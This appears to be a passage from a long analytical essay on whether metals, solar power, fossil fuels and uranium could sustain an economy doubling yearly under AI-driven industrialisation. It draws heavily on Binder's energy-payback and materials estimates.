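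In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to improve the fit. This reduced the average error by 18 percent, and the adjusted model showed resource depletion causing a collapse between 2024 and 2030. Before the adjustment, the business as usual scenario had an error of 0.33, only slightly better than the 0.35 for business as usual 2.

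A better fit doesn't make the forecast much more credible. Among other adjustments, the algorithm raised the share of working-age people in the labour force from 75 to 102 percent, so the model now has more workers than people of working age. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peaks. Their industrial curve implied a large slump by 2025, but car production hasn't followed it, according to the essay *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*. World GDP grew 3.1 percent that year. These figures don't look like the start of a collapse, though the forecast period has four years left.

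### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who expected population growth to exhaust the planet's resources, to bet on raw material prices. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they staked $200 on each. If the metals cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would.

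All five became cheaper. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 percent and copper by about 20 percent, but nickel and chromium fell only slightly, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). Ehrlich sent Simon $576.07. This reflected a 36 percent fall in the average price, according to Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*. (After inflation, the original $1,000 was worth about $1,580 in 1990.)

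Simon was lucky with the dates of his bet with Ehrlich. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, checked all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 62 percent of them, along with 60 percent of the 25-year periods. The 1980s were among Ehrlich's 15 worst decades. But the ten-year periods overlap, so they amount to only about ten separate bets, and the data end in 2008, after a steep rise in metal prices. When Our World in Data compared prices at the start and end of each decade, metal by metal, the two men would have won about equally often.

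Long-run prices are better evidence than the result of a bet over any one decade. The five metals cost roughly as much in 2020 as in 1900, although yearly output rose about 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. This favours Simon, though it doesn't measure how much metal is left. *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* (Lawn, 2010) argues that prices show the relative scarcity of resources, not their absolute scarcity. A flat copper price mainly shows that miners could keep up with demand growing about 3 percent a year.

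### Whether the record applies to much faster growth

People who expect an industrial explosion often argue that raw materials have never capped economic growth, so a sceptic has to explain why they would now. A plausible mechanism is that shortages raise prices, and higher prices pay for exploration, better extraction and substitutes. Faster growth needn't weaken this mechanism. An economy that doubled every year could also double its drilling rigs, laboratories and AI researchers, so the effort available for each extra tonne of metal would stay the same.

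However, the record would look just as good shortly before a limit took effect. Donella Meadows, one of the researchers behind *The Limits to Growth*, recounted that after losing the bet, Ehrlich compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports at the tenth floor that all is going well. The claim also holds only for the industrial era, because a shortage of land limited growth for most of history before then.

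The record also covers much less growth than an industrial explosion would involve. Copper output has doubled five and a half times since 1900, and a thousandfold increase would take ten more doublings. American oil output in 2024 was only twice its 1955 level. If it had kept its earlier pace of doubling every 8.7 years, it would have doubled eight times. Cheaper imports explain part of the difference. Shale oil disproved Hubbert's forecast of permanent decline, but he was right that the earlier growth couldn't last.

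A crude rule uses past growth to estimate the chance of further growth. Suppose output has grown by n factors of ten without reaching a limit, and today is equally likely to be any point in the whole run of growth. The chance of at least m more factors of ten is then n / (n + m).

| Record used | Growth so far | Chance of another tenfold | Chance of another thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| World economy since farming began | About 30,000-fold | 82% | 60% |
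| Copper output since 1900 | 46-fold | 63% | 36% |
| World economy over the past 75 years | 14-fold | 53% | 28% |

The rule leaves out everything geologists know, and its result depends heavily on which record one chooses. But each record supports another tenfold increase much better than a thousandfold one. A sceptic therefore needs fairly strong evidence to argue that resources will run out within the next few doublings, and much less to argue that they will run out by the tenth.

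Another difference is that an economy that doubled every year couldn't wait as long for output to recover. American oil output took 48 years to pass its 1970 peak, and about a quarter of a century passed before Illinois had its second boom. These delays overstate the problem, though, because cheap oil from elsewhere often left companies with little reason to hurry. A severe shortage would attract far more money and research.

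Whether extra effort would be enough depends on how much effort each tonne of metal requires. If the effort per tonne stayed constant, copper would go on costing about 0.3 percent of GDP. But if the effort per tonne doubled each time the economy doubled, copper would cost almost 10 percent of GDP after five doublings and 77 percent after eight.

So far, better methods have roughly offset poorer ore, but those improvements took 125 years. An economy that doubled every year would need a similar amount of progress every five and a half years. AI researchers might manage this more easily in ore processing than in exploration, where drilling has to proceed in stages.

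## How fast solar power can grow

An economy with plenty of energy could get metal from poor ore, seawater and ordinary rock, so growth in energy supply matters more than the supply of any one metal. Solar power has the best recent record of growth. Solar panels worldwide generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, over 8 percent of all electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The one-year rise of 600 terawatt-hours was the largest on record for any energy source, apart from rebounds after economic shocks.

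That output averages 0.32 TW, while the world uses energy of all kinds at a rate of about 20 TW. Solar output would have to double six times to match that rate.

### The growth record

Manufacturers rate panels by their output in full sun. Nights, clouds and low sun reduce the average to about an eighth of that, so a gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) of panels delivers about 0.12 GW on average. The table shows the rated capacity of all the world's panels. The figures come from *14th Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (de l'Epine, 2026), presented for IEA PVPS, a solar research programme linked to the International Energy Agency. The last row adds a forecast by the research company BloombergNEF.

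| Period | Capacity at start (GW) | Capacity at end (GW) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | 41 | 231 | 2.0 years |
| 2015–2020 | 231 | 780 | 2.8 years |
| 2020–2025 | 780 | 2,974 | 2.6 years |
| 2026 (forecast) | 2,974 | 3,530 | 4.0 years |

Solar capacity has doubled six times since 2010, while copper output takes 23 years to double. If solar continued at its average pace since 2010, six more doublings would take about 15 years.

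Estimates of the solar capacity added worldwide in 2025 vary widely. The International Renewable Energy Agency counted 511 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA*. PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025* gives 647 GW, based on data from the think tank Ember. IEA PVPS's *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026) gives about 690 GW. Some agencies count the direct current that panels produce, and others count the smaller amount of alternating current that reaches the grid. India's additions in 2025, for example, were 49 GW in direct current and 38 GW in alternating current. Many small systems also go unregistered, and de l'Epine classed 90 GW of the 2025 total as an expert guess.

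Factories could make far more solar panels than people install. Purified silicon, called polysilicon, is made into ingots, then wafers, cells and finally panels. At the end of 2025, the world's factories could make over 1,230 GW a year of polysilicon, ingots and wafers, 1,260 GW of cells and 1,460 GW of panels, according to VDMA's *ITRPV 17 Edition* (2026), a roadmap from a German engineering association. Manufacturers shipped only 706 GW that year (TaiyangNews, *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*), so panel factories ran at less than half of capacity. This excess capacity has lasted for years. In 2023, panel factories made 736 GW and could have made over 1,400 GW (Kaizuka, 2026). The surplus has caused a price war, which China is trying to end with new rules against selling below cost (Caixin Global, *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry*,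 2026).

Doubling the world's solar capacity within a year would require nearly 3,000 GW of new panels. That is 4.3 times the amount installed in 2025 and 2.4 times what polysilicon and wafer plants can make in a year. Doubling the total amount of copper ever mined within a year would require mines to produce 35 times as much as they do now. The increase needed for solar is much smaller because the industry already adds about 30 percent to its stock each year, compared with 3 percent for copper.

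### From low forecasts to high ones

For nearly two decades, most forecasters underestimated how fast solar would grow. The IEA made this mistake so consistently that a new book examines it (Hannam, *Chart of the Day*, 2026).

In 2026 forecasts were too high instead of too low. BloombergNEF expected 649 GW of installations in August but cut its forecast to 556 GW in November, well below the 655 GW it had counted for 2025. Its analysts wrote that "2026 is the year when the forecasts turn out to have been too optimistic", according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). The IEA expects 547 GW, down from 634 GW, which would be the first fall in over a decade.

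Growth had been slowing before that. Yearly installations rose by 85 percent in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 12 percent in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026) reports that both forecasters expect installations to start rising again in 2027, but only to about the 2025 level by 2030 (632 GW for the IEA and 658 GW for BloombergNEF). At that pace, the next doubling of capacity would take five or six years. Given the forecasters' record, these numbers could be much too high or much too low.

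### Why growth slows in the leading countries

China installed 383 GW of solar power in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, and BloombergNEF expects it to install 243 GW in 2026. Until June 2025, Chinese solar developers received a guaranteed price for their power. The government then made new projects compete in auctions and sell on the open market, where midday power had become very cheap in provinces with many panels. State-owned developers typically want a return of 6.5 percent and others want 8 percent, and they have put off projects that fall short.

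Panels in the same place produce power at the same hours, so adding more lowers the midday price and sometimes forces grid operators to switch panels off, which is called curtailment. In many countries, permits and grid connections have also become larger obstacles than the price of panels, according to pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026). The number of countries with enough panels to meet a tenth of their electricity demand rose from 18 in 2023 to 35 by the end of 2025.

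Solar power has grown fastest in countries that started late. According to de l'Epine, yearly installations grew by an average of 107 percent a year in India and 89 percent in Saudi Arabia between 2023 and 2025, but by only 4 percent in the European Union, and they fell in Japan. India is an example of how fast a large country can increase its installations, though doubling yearly installations is much less than doubling total capacity.

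The share of electricity demand that solar can meet before its growth slows varies greatly between countries. In Pakistan, panels could meet about 30 percent of demand, yet installations grew by 44 percent a year, almost entirely through systems that households and businesses bought for themselves, according to the IEA. In China, growth slowed when panels could meet only about 12 percent. The difference suggests that prices, grids and policy matter more than any fixed limit on solar's share.

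The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about how fast solar power could grow in an economy where robots do the work. Panel factories are idle for lack of buyers, and an economy that needed far more energy would buy cheap midday power or run its machines when the sun shone. But the batteries and power lines that make solar power useful at other times would have to grow as fast as the panels, and building them also takes energy and materials.

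### Energy payback as a ceiling

Making a panel uses energy before the panel delivers any. Suppose all the world's panels produce an average power P, and each takes a time τ to return the energy used to build it. If capacity grows at a continuous rate r, the new panels add r × P of output a year, and building them uses energy at the rate r × P × τ. The power left for everything else is

P × (1 − rτ)

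If solar panels have an energy payback time of one year and supply 1 TW, growing capacity by 30 percent a year takes 0.3 TW and leaves 0.7 TW for other uses. At a continuous growth rate of 100 percent a year, which doubles capacity every eight months, construction uses the whole output. Faster growth would take more energy than the panels supply, so the maximum growth rate is 1/τ, where τ is the energy payback time. The table shows the share of output that construction uses.

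| Growth | 1.6-year payback | 1-year payback | 10-day payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 5% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 30 percent | 48% | 30% | 0.8% |
| Yearly doubling (rate 0.69) | 111% | 69% | 1.9% |
| Continuous rate of 100 percent | 160% | 100% | 2.7% |

The formula assumes that panels start working as soon as factories have used the energy to make them. A delay of T years multiplies the share by e^(rT). With a one-year payback and a six-month delay, yearly doubling would take 98 percent of the output instead of 69 percent.

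Solar capacity can grow faster than the ceiling while other sources supply the energy to build it. With an energy payback time of one year, doubling today's solar output would take 0.32 TW for a year, less than 2 percent of world energy use. But the fifth doubling would take about 5 TW for a year, a quarter of present use, so the ceiling starts to matter once solar has become a main source of energy.

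Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Some published figures are shorter because they count each unit of electricity as the larger amount of fuel energy that a power station would burn to make it. This makes sense for measuring fuel savings, but an economy that runs entirely on electricity can use only the electricity itself for building.

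### Today's panels in an all-electric economy

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder extends the idea of payback to every industry. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment must run to produce enough output to replace itself, including whatever its suppliers use. He compares an economy that uses today's mix of energy sources with one that runs only on electricity from present-day solar farms. In both, robots do the work, factories run day and night, and there are no buildings or equipment just for human workers.

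| Industry | Payback, today's energy mix | Payback, all-electric with solar |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.11 years | 0.01 years |
| Electric power | 0.08 | 1.57 |
| Machine tools | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Computing | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| **Maximum growth rate of the economy** | **1.15 a year** | **0.48 a year** |

Power generation becomes by far the slowest industry to reproduce itself. A gas-fired plant can take little energy to build because most of the energy it uses comes later, as fuel, while a solar farm needs nearly all of its energy before it opens. The 1.57-year payback alone limits growth to 0.64 a year. The other industries' needs reduce this to 0.48, which means doubling every 1.4 years, even with no construction delays.

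An economy running only on today's solar farms therefore couldn't double every year. Energy isn't the only constraint, though. When Binder makes energy free in the fossil-fuel case, the maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because industries such as machine tools and steel then limit growth.

### A power system built to last one year

Manufacturers design solar panels to last about 25 years outdoors, and most of a panel's mass is there to make it durable. Since long-lived machines are of little use in a fast-growing economy, Binder asks how little material a solar power system would need if every part had to last only a year.

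His panel is a plastic film that machines unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass-covered panel. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that half a micrometre is enough. It uses about 0.02 grams of absorber per watt of rated output, while TaiyangNews reports that silicon panels are expected to need about 1.3 grams of polysilicon per watt even in 2036. At 25 percent efficiency in a sunny place, the film averages 40 watts per square metre and generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day.

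Iron-air batteries supply power at night. They turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge, and the iron rusts again as they discharge. They return only about 55 percent of the electricity used to charge them, compared with 85 to 90 percent for lithium-ion batteries. But lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material for each unit of energy stored, and mining iron ore takes very little energy.

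A system of solar panels, batteries and 1,000 km of power lines generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Lines and other electrical equipment account for 64 percent of that construction energy, batteries for 19 percent and panels for 17 percent. Distance has the largest effect on the time needed, which rises to 28 days at 3,000 km and falls to four with no long-distance lines. If each material were made with the theoretical minimum energy, the 1,000 km system would need just over three days.

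Over such a distance, batteries reduce the total, because a line without storage has to carry the midday peak and needs about 2.5 times as much conductor as one carrying the same average power steadily.

#### Adding the factories

The ten-day figure excludes the energy needed to build the factories. In a slowly growing economy, that energy is spread over decades of output. But if the economy grows at rate r, the average age of its equipment is only 1/r, so faster growth raises the construction energy per unit of output.

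Binder measures this with a break-even time, the time a factory must run before it has processed as much energy as its construction used. If step i of production takes tᵢ days of the system's output directly and has a break-even time of bᵢ days, its full cost is tᵢ × (1 + r × bᵢ). Adding up all the steps gives a payback of A + rB, where A is the sum of the tᵢ and B is the sum of the products tᵢ × bᵢ. Since growth reaches its ceiling when r times the payback equals 1, the maximum rate satisfies

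B × r² + A × r = 1

For the 1,000 km system with storage, A is 10.4 days and B is 154 days squared. This gives a rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Three of the 36 kinds of plant account for 60 percent of B:

| Process | Direct energy (days of output) | Break-even time (days) | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting | 2.97 | 16 | 30% |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 | 19% |
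| Making silicon power switches | 0.12 | 151 | 11% |

Aluminium smelters come first because they use a lot of energy, even though they quickly make up for the energy used to make their equipment. Chip-like power switches take little energy to make but require an elaborate factory.

Finally, Binder adds delays. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week, new panels produce no power until sunrise, and most factories take two to three weeks to build, or up to five if their furnaces must warm up slowly. The last column includes these delays but assumes that materials spend no time in transit.

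| Design | Energy payback | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long lines, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9 days |
| No long lines, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

The doubling time stays between roughly ten days and a month when up to 12 days of transport and waiting are allowed at every link in the supply chain.

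### How much could be wrong

Nobody has built this system, and several parts of it are unproven. But doubling in two weeks is so much faster than doubling in a year that even large errors might not matter much.

Perovskites break down in moisture, and the film would have to survive a year of wind, dust and sun behind very thin protective layers. If it failed after three months in an economy that doubled every year, building and replacing the power system, not counting the factories, would take about 5.4 percent of output, compared with 4.0 percent if everything lasted a year. Poor durability would create a great deal of waste, including a gram or two of lead per square metre of film, but it wouldn't stop yearly doubling.

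The battery depends on an iron-based catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year. If the catalyst failed, simpler ones could replace it, and storage efficiency would fall only slightly, from 55 to about 50 percent.

The factory estimates are harder to judge. Binder used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help design the system, work out the lightest plant for each step and estimate how long each would take to build. He compared the ten most important plants with the matching US industries. Most needed between one-sixth and all of the equipment those industries use today, and two needed more. For final delivery of materials, he assumed that trucks running around the clock would need only one-nineteenth as much. When he gave every factory as much equipment as today's industries have, the doubling time rose from 13 to 32 days. The comparison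 is a useful check on the factories, but it still assumes that the film and battery designs are sound.

Only a very large error there could change the conclusion. If every part of the system took ten times as much energy to make as Binder estimates, both A and B would be ten times larger, and the doubling time before delays would be about 81 days.

Perfect coordination is probably the least realistic assumption. Binder assumes that materials arrive exactly when factories need them, with no shortages, permit disputes or badly planned plants. The delay formula r = g × e^(−rT) gives a rough idea of how far growth would slow with worse coordination. A ten-day payback sets g at about 35 a year. If every part of the system took a year to go from raw material to working power plant, r would fall to about 2.6, which is still a doubling about every 14 weeks.

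The system would also have to grow from nothing. If the first factories produced 1 GW of average output, the system would need about 14 doublings to reach today's world energy use. That would take seven or eight months if it doubled every 16 days, but 14 years if it doubled every year. Silicon panels, which large factories already make, would probably have to supply much of the early growth.

Given these tests, energy payback would be unlikely to prevent yearly doubling once the necessary technology existed. The tests don't show that an economy could double in weeks. Binder's figure is an upper bound, because it includes only the industries that build the power system. He expects mining and smelting to keep up, but thinks vehicles, robots and chips could be slower because they need longer supply chains.

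### Materials for the power system

Binder also calculated how much of each element the system would need at different sizes. For each element, the table uses his figures to show the average power output at which the system would contain all of the world's present reserves.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Output that uses up reserves | Doublings from 20 TW |
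|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW | 1.6 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 TW | 1.8 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 TW | 4.6 |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 TW | 4.8 |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 TW | 5.8 |
| Lead | 6.1 | 95 | 1,600 TW | 6.3 |
| Iron | 2,750 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW | 7.3 |

Binder estimates that caesium and iodine would run short first, at about 100 TW, and tin near 1 petawatt (PW, or 1,000 TW). Extracting iodine from seawater and using caesium-free designs should avoid the first two shortages. He doesn't mention nickel in his discussion, but his figures show that demand for it would exceed reserves at about the same point as tin. Drawing on nickel resources of at least 350 million tonnes would raise the nickel limit to about 1.4 PW.

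He expects copper to run short only when panels cover most of the land, at close to 6 PW. That relies on deposits nobody has found yet. The system would use up present reserves at 1.1 PW and all identified deposits at 1.7 PW. At 6 PW it would need 5.3 billion tonnes, slightly more than the 5 billion the USGS estimates for identified and undiscovered deposits together. Aluminium could replace some of the copper, but the converters would have to be larger.

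These amounts cover only what the system contains at one time. If its parts lasted a year and nobody recycled them, a system that doubled every year would use twice as much of each element in total, so reserves would run out one doubling sooner.

The table also leaves out the machines that use the power, which could need far more metal than the power system itself. The world now has about 530 million tonnes of copper in use and consumes energy at 20 TW, or 27 million tonnes of copper per terawatt. Binder's power system contains less than 0.9 million tonnes per terawatt. If the machines in a future economy needed only a tenth of today's copper per terawatt, they would still need three times as much as the power system.

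## Fossil and nuclear energy: fuel supply and construction speed

Coal, oil and gas supply more than four-fifths of the world's energy, so an economy that suddenly began to double every year would run mostly on them at first. Nuclear power could supply some of the energy too. Reactors produced 2,702 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about as much as all the world's solar panels, and unlike the panels they also run at night. How much growth these sources could support depends on how much fuel remains and how quickly new power stations can be built.

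### Oil, gas and coal

Most of the copper ever mined is still in use, but most oil is burned soon after extraction. Binder therefore estimates how much oil it took to make today's buildings and machines. The world had extracted 1,572 billion barrels by the end of 2024. Investment has taken about a quarter of world GDP, and the industries behind it use 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the average. From this he concludes that about a third of past oil use, or 500 billion barrels, went into capital that still exists. He assumes that duplicating this capital would take as much again, and thinks companies can still recover about 1,500 billion barrels.

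Building a second economy of today's size would take another 500 billion barrels of oil. Transport, chemical plants and furnaces would use 200 to 500 billion more during construction, for a total of 700 to 1,000 billion. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than remains. Heating oil shale, a rock that contains solid organic matter, might yield another 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels, but at a very high cost.

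The one-third share is a rough guess. The table shows how large the economy could become before oil ran out if the share were different, taking the middle of Binder's range for other uses. The last column replaces his 1,500 billion barrels with the 6,160 billion that Nachtrieb and Smith take from the IEA.

| Share of past oil that went into capital | Economy when 1,500 billion barrels run out | Economy when 6,160 billion run out |
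|---|---|---|
| One-sixth | 3.5 times today's | 11 times |
| One-third | 2.7 times | 8 times |
| One-half | 2.3 times | 6 times |

Halving or raising the share changes the result by much less than one doubling, while using the larger resource estimate adds about one and a half doublings. Binder's figure for the share is probably too high, because steel and cement plants burn mainly coal and much of the world's oil goes into cars. He may also overestimate the other uses. If the second economy took only a year to build, those uses would consume about 50 billion barrels at today's rate per unit of output.

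Current oil production would be too low to build that fast. The 500 billion barrels needed for construction are 14 times what the world now produces in a year, so annual output would have to double almost four times to match that amount. Copper mines would start with a similar shortfall.

Natural gas would last longer than oil, because the world has used only 16 percent of its recoverable gas, compared with 51 percent of its recoverable oil. Binder assumes that a quarter of past gas use went into capital. On that basis, an economy ten times the size of today's would use up 88 percent of all recoverable gas, and he expects supply to become a serious constraint at eight to ten times today's size. The next table gives his estimates of how much equipment each unit of fuel would require, relative to today, as companies turn to poorer deposits.

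| Size of economy | Oil | Gas | Coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 5 times | 3–5 times, if oil shale works | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 times | Not enough oil | 3–4 times | 4 times |

Coal gets more expensive because mines have to go deeper. A surface mine in Wyoming's Powder River Basin produces 29 tonnes per miner-hour, while an underground mine in Appalachia produces 2.4. Based on Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the coal resource is large enough to supply the world's present energy use for about 900 years, or for nine years if energy use doubled every year.

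The carbon dioxide would cause serious harm well before then. Suppose coal supplied all the world's energy and use doubled every year. In five years, the world would burn about 1,000 billion tonnes of coal, roughly today's proved reserves, and release about 2,700 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is 70 times what the energy sector emitted in 2025. Climate scientists expect about 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so those five years would warm the planet by about another 1.2°C. Power stations could capture most of the gas, but capture would use a sizeable part of their output, and the pipelines and underground storage would have to double every year too.

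Electricity can replace much of this fuel, and an electric motor uses about a third as much energy as an engine doing the same job. When Binder removes fossil fuels from his model of the US economy, electricity demand rises by only 42 percent.

### How fast countries have built reactors

In 1974, after the first oil shock, the French government decided to get most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. It ordered a few standard designs in large batches. Nuclear capacity doubled twice in ten years, from about 14 GW at the end of 1980 to about 56 GW at the end of 1990.

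China is now building faster than France did, though from a larger base. It has 64 reactors with a capacity of 64 GW and is building 37 more, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. The IEA expects it to reach 100 GW by around 2030. Of the eleven reactors on which construction began in 2025, nine are in China and two are in Russia, according to *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026*, an annual survey by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

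| Programme | Capacity added a year | Construction time per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1980s | 4 GW | About 6 years |
| China, to 2030 | 7–8 GW | 5–7 years |
| United States, France and Finland, reactors begun since 2000 | 0.3 GW | 10–17 years |
| Whole world, 2025 | 3 GW | 5–14 years |

The 3 GW of nuclear capacity that opened in 2025 only made up for reactors that closed. Even without closures, the new reactors would have added about 2.5 GW of average output, compared with about 80 GW from the solar panels installed that year.

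Governments want to triple nuclear capacity by 2050, which is only 1.6 doublings. The World Nuclear Association calculates that even this would require builders to start about six times as many reactors a year by the mid-2030s.

### Why a reactor takes years

The fastest recent reactors to be built were Zhangzhou 1 and 2 in China, which took 61 and 62 months, and the slowest was Flamanville 3 in France, which took 204 months, according to *Nuclear Plants Improve Performance* in the newsletter of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. These times run from first concrete to first power, so they leave out the years spent choosing a site and getting a licence.

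Some of the work is slow for physical reasons. The pressure vessel that holds the fuel has steel walls about 20 cm thick, and only a few forges in the world can shape ingots of several hundred tonnes into its largest rings. Crews pour the concrete in stages around dense steel reinforcement, and inspectors must check welds and pours before the next stage covers them.

The same kind of nuclear plant takes three times as long to build in some countries as in others, so physics can't explain most of the delay. At Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, engineers were still changing the design during construction. At Vogtle in Georgia, the owners had to replace the main contractor partway through, and the cost rose from about $5,600 to $14,700 per kilowatt. At Flamanville in France, welders had to redo faulty welds. France and Finland had each gone more than a decade without starting a reactor, so they had lost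 many of their experienced crews and suppliers. China has kept its crews and suppliers because it builds one design after another without a break.

Robots could make up for the shortage of construction crews and work at night, and companies could build more forges. Japan built Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in just over three years in the 1990s with human workers, so construction times well below three years seem possible. Nobody has shown that a large reactor can be built in a few months, as Binder's fastest-growing economies would need.

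The energy payback formula for solar panels also applies to reactors. Construction uses a share rτ × e^(rT) of the fleet's output, where r is the growth rate, τ the payback time and T the average delay between using energy for construction and starting the reactor. Builders use the energy gradually, so T is about half the construction time. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder puts the payback time of present-day power sources at about a year.

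| Construction time | Share of output used, 1-year payback | Share used, 5-week payback |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 390% | 39% |
| 2 years | 139% | 14% |
| 1 year | 98% | 10% |
| 6 months | 82% | 8% |

If nuclear capacity doubled every year, reactors like today's couldn't supply the energy for their own expansion, even if each took two years to build. Capacity could still grow that fast for a while using energy from other sources. Much lighter plants would solve this problem, and Binder thinks the theoretical minimum energy payback time for nuclear power is days to weeks, similar to solar. He still prefers solar because large plants take so long to build.

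### Small reactors

Small modular reactors produce up to about 300 MW, compared with 1,000 MW or more for a standard reactor. They are designed to be built mostly in a factory and shipped to the site in pieces. Their smaller vessels don't need the largest forges, and a factory that makes the same reactor many times should get faster at it. But a small reactor needs more steel, concrete and staff per unit of power.

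More than 80 small reactor designs are under development, but few have gone beyond the design stage. Early in 2026 the IEA counted one small reactor operating on land in China and one on a Russian barge. Two more were under construction, a 125 MW unit in China and a 300 MW unit in Russia, and the IEA expected work to start soon on others in Canada, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The first projects have been slow. The Russian barge took 12 years, and China's 125 MW unit, begun in 2021, has already taken nearly as long as the much larger reactors at Zhangzhou.

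The first reactors are a poor test of factory production, because nobody has yet built a series. If factory production worked, an economy full of robots could manage the number of reactors needed. About 80,000 reactors of 300 MW each could supply 20 TW of electricity; by comparison, car factories now make tens of millions of vehicles a year. But the reactor factories would have to be built first, and sites, cooling water and grid connections would have to keep up with their output.

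### Uranium

Nachtrieb and Smith put the world's uranium resources at 10.7 million tonnes. Reactors need about 59,000 tonnes a year, so those resources would last 181 years at constant use, 62 years at 3 percent growth and seven years if use doubled every year.

The 10.7 million tonnes include uranium that miners would leave behind or lose in processing. The recoverable amount is 7.9 million tonnes, according to Rosatom Newsletter's *Uranium* (2026), and using that figure shortens the seven years by about five months. New reactors would shorten the period further, because a reactor's first load of fuel takes roughly three times as much uranium as a year's refuelling, and half the reactors in a fleet that doubled every year would be less than a year old.

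Today's reactors get about 525 gigajoules of heat from each kilogram of natural uranium. The whole uranium resource would therefore yield 5,620 exajoules, less than nine years of the world's present energy use. If nuclear power doubled every year, it would reach about six times the world's present energy use by the time the uranium ran out.

Higher prices would make more uranium worth mining. NEA and IAEA's *Uranium 2024* (2025), the standard survey by two intergovernmental nuclear agencies, counts 5.9 million tonnes that mines could produce for up to $130 a kilogram and 7.9 million for up to $260. At $260, the uranium would add only about half a cent to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, so reactor operators could afford uranium from much poorer ore. According to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Latest Red Book stresses need for boosts in uranium development* (2025), the same survey lists another 7.9 million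 tonnes in deposits that geologists expect to find and 57 million in unconventional sources. Phosphate rock is the best known of these sources.

Mining capacity is likely to limit uranium supply sooner than the amount in the ground. World output was 54,345 tonnes in 2023, below the 2016 peak of almost 63,000, according to Rosatom Newsletter's *Money Flows Back Into Uranium*. The industry expects demand to pass 150,000 tonnes by 2040, but the mines and stockpiles it can identify would supply only about half of that. In some countries, permits alone take over a decade. Over a sixth of the world's known uranium is at Olympic Dam in Australia, where it is mined together with copper, so its supply depends partly on how much copper the mine produces.

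### Breeder reactors and seawater

Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which turns into plutonium when it absorbs a neutron. A breeder reactor makes more plutonium this way than it uses, so over time it can burn most of the uranium and get about 60 times as much energy from each kilogram. Breeders could supply as much energy as the world now uses with 20,000 tonnes of uranium a year, a third of what reactors need today.

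Seawater contains about 3.3 milligrams of uranium per tonne, or 4.5 billion tonnes in all. Pumping enough seawater up 10 metres to extract a kilogram of uranium would use about 18 percent of the electricity an ordinary reactor generates from that kilogram, or 0.3 percent of what a breeder generates. Sorbents hung in ocean currents would avoid the pumping, and published estimates of the cost of uranium collected this way range from a few hundred dollars to about $1,000 a kilogram. Even $1,000 would add only two cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. Nobody extracts uranium from seawater commercially, because mined uranium is cheaper.

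The table shows what each source would add. The yearly doubling starts from today's nuclear output.

| Uranium source | Years of present world energy use | Years with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Identified deposits | 9 | 7 |
| All deposits, including undiscovered and unconventional | 61 | 10 |
| Identified deposits, with breeders | 530 | 13 |
| Seawater | 3,700 | 16 |
| Seawater, with breeders | 220,000 | 22 |

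Breeders have their own speed limit, because each new one needs a starting load of plutonium or enriched uranium. Let M be the amount of such fuel that a reactor ties up, including used fuel waiting for reprocessing, and C the amount it consumes in a year. The breeding ratio B is the amount of new fuel it makes for each unit consumed. If all the surplus goes into new reactors, the fleet grows at the rate

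r = (B − 1) × C / M

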